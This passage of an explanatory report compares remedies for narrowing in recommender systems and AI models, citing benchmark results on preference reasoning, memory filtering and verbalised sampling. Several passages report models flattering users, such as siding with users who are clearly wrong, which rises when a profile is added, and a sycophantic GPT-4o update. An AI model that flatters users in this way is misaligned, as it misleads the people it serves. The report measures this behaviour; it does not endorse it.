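At λ = 0.7, Ana gets the satirical documentary instead of the romantic comedy, and the total predicted score of her two videos falls from 1.43 to 1.33. At λ = 0.5, she gets the nature documentary, and the total falls to 1.01. The real loss may be smaller, since the service has little evidence about how much she likes documentaries.

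MMR only compares items within one person's list. If everyone's list pairs the same hit comedy with the same hit documentary, each person gets more variety, but collective diversity hardly changes.

### Exploration, and whether random items help

Exploration means showing people some items to find out whether they like them. In the feed with two genres, the service gets two fewer clicks per round if it reserves ten of the 100 places for genre B, because those posts get four clicks where A posts would have got six. In return, the service keeps learning about B. The chance that the user clicks on none of the ten B posts is 0.6%, compared with 36% for two posts.

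A large catalogue has thousands of kinds of item, so choosing at random wastes most of the places in a feed. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much random items help. They argue that a narrow feed may just reflect narrow taste, so they measured how much a feed widens for someone trying to broaden it.

A language model played 200 users, with tastes based on real people's histories. In one run, their instructions were to watch some films outside their taste. In another, the same users relied on the recommender and mostly watched what suited them. The recommender retrained after each of eight rounds. The "bubble escape potential" is

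categories recommended to users who explore / categories recommended to users who don't

If the explorers get 12 categories each and the others get 10, the ratio is 1.2. A higher ratio should mean that the bubble is easier to leave.

The more accurate recommenders generally had lower escape potential. On film data, an accurate recommender called TiCoSeRec had an escape potential of 1.24. For 26% of users, its top 20 included the last film the real user had watched, which the researchers had held back. Random recommendations scored 1.35 on escape potential but included that film for only 0.1% of users.

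The researchers then replaced part of the lists from two recommenders with random items. Escape potential fell until about 30% of the items were random, then rose, returning to its original level only at about 70%. They conclude that mild randomness doesn't work.

That conclusion depends on using a ratio, which can fall even when everyone's feed becomes more varied. If random items add three categories to both groups in the example, the ratio goes from 12/10 to 15/13, or from 1.2 to about 1.15. The study therefore shows only that small doses of random items don't widen the relative gap between people who explore and people who don't. They may still add variety for both groups.

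The score of 1.35 for random recommendations is also odd. Random recommendations don't depend on what users do, so the two groups should get equally varied lists and the ratio should be about 1. The explorers' instructions also gave them the highest activity level, so they may have paged through more recommendations. If so, every score partly reflects how much the users looked at. The result is a reason to test random exploration before relying on it, but not good evidence against it.

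### Changing the recommendations or persuading the user

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment comparing two ways of getting people to watch more news. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the US, who installed a browser extension for four weeks, and analyzed data from the 1,188 who watched enough videos.

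For one group, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes during weeks two and three, which added news to their viewing history. The videos came from 39 outlets that experts had rated as reliable. Half were from centrist outlets, a quarter from left-leaning and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a button linking to YouTube's news section. The control group saw no change.

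| News as a share of | Hidden videos | Banner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, week 1 | 7.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Recommendations, weeks 2–3 | 16.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Videos watched, week 1 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Videos watched, weeks 2–3 | 18.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The hidden videos led people to watch about one more news video per day of use than the control group did. The banner had no significant effect, and only 12.7% of the people who saw it ever clicked the button. Participants already agreed strongly that news matters (4.05 out of 5 on average), so lack of conviction doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

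The balanced selection also made recommendations less partisan. For very conservative participants, the average slant of recommended news and political videos fell from 0.35 to 0.24, where 0 is neutral. These participants still chose videos more partisan than the recommendations, as the viewers in Hosseinmardi's study did.

Making the feed more varied changed what people were shown and what they watched. It didn't reduce their use of YouTube, which matters because the company depends on advertising. It also didn't change their political participation, their polarisation or the accuracy of their beliefs, at least within two weeks.

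The remedy may also have made participants' profiles less accurate, because YouTube was working from a history they hadn't created themselves. In week four, after the hidden videos had stopped, news still made up 19.0% of recommendations but only 8.7% of what people watched. This was around Christmas for most participants, which may explain some of the drop in viewing. A platform could avoid distorting profiles by ranking news higher without altering anyone's history.

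Someone would still have to choose the outlets. If YouTube promoted the same 39 outlets to everyone, individual diversity could rise while collective diversity fell, as in the example of the eight shoppers and the hit record.

### Working out whether a preference applies

For assistants, the most detailed remedy for profile-based substitution is RP-Reasoner, by Feng and colleagues, who also built RPEval. It uses the fact that people's wording gives clues to what they want. A parent who wanted high-protein dishes would probably have asked for them, so a request that mentions only vegetables suggests that the note about protein doesn't matter. In symbols,

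P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that someone with this intent would have phrased the request this way. The second is the chance that someone with this stored preference would have the intent in the first place. The possible intents are RPEval's three labels: Ignore, Support and Dominate.

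Language models can't calculate these probabilities directly, so RP-Reasoner uses rankings:

1. The model ranks the three intents by how well the request expresses each one without further information.
2. It ranks them again by how likely a person with this preference would be to have or accept each intent in this situation.
3. The two ranks for each intent are added, and the lowest total wins. A tie is settled at random.
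4. The model writes its answer, with the winning label as an instruction.

For the vegetable dishes, the model might rank Ignore first, Support second and Dominate third in both steps. Ignore then wins with a total of 2. If the second ranking put Support ahead of Ignore, both would total 3, and a random tie-break would determine whether the child's dinner got extra protein. Ranks also don't show by how much one intent beat another.

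The table shows how often models correctly left a preference out of a written answer when the right label was Ignore.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | RP-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 2% | 78% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made things worse, probably because its prompt included an instruction to combine the user's preferences with the situation. RP-Reasoner uses about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 still handled nearly all Support and Dominate cases correctly, but Qwen's accuracy on Support cases fell from 94% to 78%.

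RP-Reasoner helps much less when a person has several stored preferences. The share of answers in which GPT-5 handled all of them correctly rose from 1% to 25%. Nearly all of this gain came from requests to which none of the preferences applied, where the share rose from 0% to 55%. When only some applied, it rose from 1% to 4%. An assistant that someone has used for years will often face this mixed case.

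The researchers also tried RP-Reasoner on failures from a commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. Their detailed results are less impressive, because RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of these cases and an ordinary prompt already did so in 48%. The net gain therefore equals about half the cases the ordinary prompt got wrong.

### Why checking for relevance doesn't restore the missing options

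Wang and colleagues tested a simpler check with PRISK. Before answering, the model reasoned about whether the question required the profile and memories. In the table, higher scores are better for both irrelevant remarks and useful-item recall.

| Model | Irrelevant remarks, before and after | Recall, before and after | Recall without personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6% → 38.9% | 83.0% |
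| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1% → 36.3% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6% → 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9% → 53.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 | 39.1% → 45.4% | 86.5% |

The check removed most of the irrelevant remarks but recovered only 12% to 29% of the lost recall. Its effect on sycophancy was mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from almost 0 to 42.5, not far below the 52.1 it scored without personal information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 34.0, compared with 99.8 without personal information.

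Wang and colleagues think that personal information changes which answers the model considers, even when the model doesn't mention it. There may also be a simpler reason. The student's age and income are relevant to a question about earning money, so they pass the check, and the assistant still leaves out tutoring. Wang and colleagues didn't test a more direct remedy, which would be to have the model list the options without the profile and then use the profile only to rank them.

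### Filtering memories

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing retrieved memories before the model answered. Three had the model judge which memories were relevant, and two condensed the memories into a shorter text. The table gives the best gains and worst losses for GPT-4o-mini.

| Methods | Best change in OP-Bench score | Effect on questions about the user's past |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, worked examples, condensing with several agents (MARAG) | +20.0% | Down by as much as 8.5% |
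| Self-criticism, condensing into organised notes (ComoRAG) | +6.7% | Roughly stable |

The methods that removed the most over-personalisation often removed useful personal information too. None of them brought OP-Bench scores close to those of the same model without memory. That is a demanding target because an assistant without memory can't make irrelevant personal remarks, though it also lacks useful information such as a user's nut allergy.

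The trade-off may come from these particular filters rather than from memory in general, since Claude Opus 4.5 largely avoided both errors in PersistBench.

A system can also filter facts before saving them. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to store lasting goals, preferences and constraints and to discard trivial, one-off facts. This should keep a profile tidy, but it wouldn't help the traveller to Australia, because a love of coffee shops is a lasting preference and would be stored. Wrongly discarded facts are also hard to detect, because there is no way to observe whether they would have been useful later.

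*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has users choose between answers that use their memories in different ways, and trains a model on their choices to learn when to use a memory. This makes sense because people differ in how much personal detail they want. But the method relies on immediate approval, as did the ratings used to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Asking for several answers at once

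None of these methods makes different users' answers less alike, and discarding memories can even make them more alike.

Raising a model's temperature setting adds randomness by making unlikely words more likely, but *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* points out that this only resamples a distribution that has already collapsed. In the example where sharpening gave answer A a 99.4% share, a temperature of 2 would still leave A with 92% if it applied to whole answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that much higher settings risk producing random, unhelpful text.

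Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalised sampling, which changes the prompt. VentureBeat quotes a sentence users can add to it: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A model asked for one coffee joke gives the most typical one, but if it is asked for five with probabilities, even a typical reply contains several jokes. A program can then pick one at random.

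In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking directly, and Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy or safety. It requires more computation because the model writes five answers for each one the program uses.

Most of the benefit of verbalised sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalised sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. In a test with simple questions and up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked only for a list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

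Who benefits from a list of answers depends on whether users see the whole list or the program draws one answer for each of them. If every couple who wants a wedding poem reads the same five, each couple has more to choose from, and the group may end up with a few different poems. If the program draws one poem for each couple, the group gets more variety, but no couple sees the alternatives.

Another option is to change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reset some of a model's layers to their state before the later stages of training. In three model families, this made answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most of them correct, and it also worked in combination with verbalised sampling. However, ordinary users of a commercial assistant can't do this.

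### Profiles people can edit and memories they can switch off

Assistants already let users read and edit much of what is stored about them. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) brings the same idea to recommenders. One model describes each film, song or item of clothing in words, and another combines the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into a written profile. The recommender then converts this text into numbers and scores items as usual. With such a system, Ana could ask for more documentaries without knowing what her 0.2 means.

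Removing a film genre from the profile text reduced that genre's share of the top 20 recommendations, and adding a genre increased its share. Edits had less effect on common genres such as drama. The most natural edit, changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", worked consistently only when the system had trained on profiles that included dislikes.

Recommendations based on a short text are less accurate because the text leaves out much of what a detailed history contains. Scores on a standard ranking measure fell by 3% to 6% for films, 3% to 18% for clothes and 9% to 32% for music, depending on the underlying recommender. A language model made all the edits, so the study doesn't show whether people would make such edits or like the results.

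There is little evidence on how many people use controls like these. Öncel and colleagues note that Instagram lets users adjust and reset the interests behind their video recommendations, but they don't report how many do. The 12.7% who clicked the news button on YouTube are at best a rough guide, since a news button isn't a profile editor. Still, that figure suggests that a company shouldn't count on a control to protect most of its users, even when the control is visible on the page.

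Switching memory off is the most thorough remedy for narrowing caused by a profile. In PRISK, average recall was about twice as high without personal information as with a profile and memory. But the user loses everything useful the assistant remembers, and has to realise in advance that the question calls for a general answer. For an important decision, the user could ask once with memory and once without to see what the personalised answer leaves out, though this means reading two answers.

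An unpersonalised mode doesn't remove every bias. Wang and colleagues report that even without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user in 67.5% of cases where the user was clearly in the wrong. Adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5 percentage points.

### Which recommender remedies work for assistants

Some remedies transfer well because assistants also search and rank. Others depend on a catalogue or a log that assistants don't have.

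| Recommender remedy | Closest counterpart in an assistant | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | Applying MMR to the passages or memories that a search returns | Varied sources don't guarantee a varied answer |
| Option to ignore the history | RP-Reasoner, relevance checks and memory filters | The model has to judge relevance from text, and often misjudges it |
| Exploration | Verbalised sampling | The assistant learns about the user only if it saves the reaction |
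| Editable profile | Editable memory summaries | Already common in assistants |
| Calibration | None that is close | Notes rarely record how often a person wants each thing |
| Exposure correction | None that is close | No list exists of the answers the assistant could have given |
| Popularity discount | None that is close | No sales count exists for ideas, poems or career options |

MMR is the easiest to transfer because it needs only a relevance score and a similarity measure. *DIVERGE* used it as one of several comparison methods for assistants that search documents, and reported that simply combining such a search with prompts asking for variety gave unsatisfactory results.

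Calibration could work in part if an assistant counted past requests. If someone asked for Italian recipes 60% of the time and Indian ones 40%, the assistant could plan a week of dinners in those proportions. But the model would have to follow them, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) explains that methods for increasing variety don't ensure this, because a varied set of answers can still have the wrong proportions. For a single dinner, the user's request is a better guide than any average.

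Users can also tell an assistant to ignore their preferences, which few recommenders allow, but they may have to be specific. When Feng and colleagues added a general reminder that some preferences might not apply, the share of cases in which GPT-5 ignored irrelevant preferences rose from 7% to 8%, while GPT-4.1's share fell from 6% to 2%.
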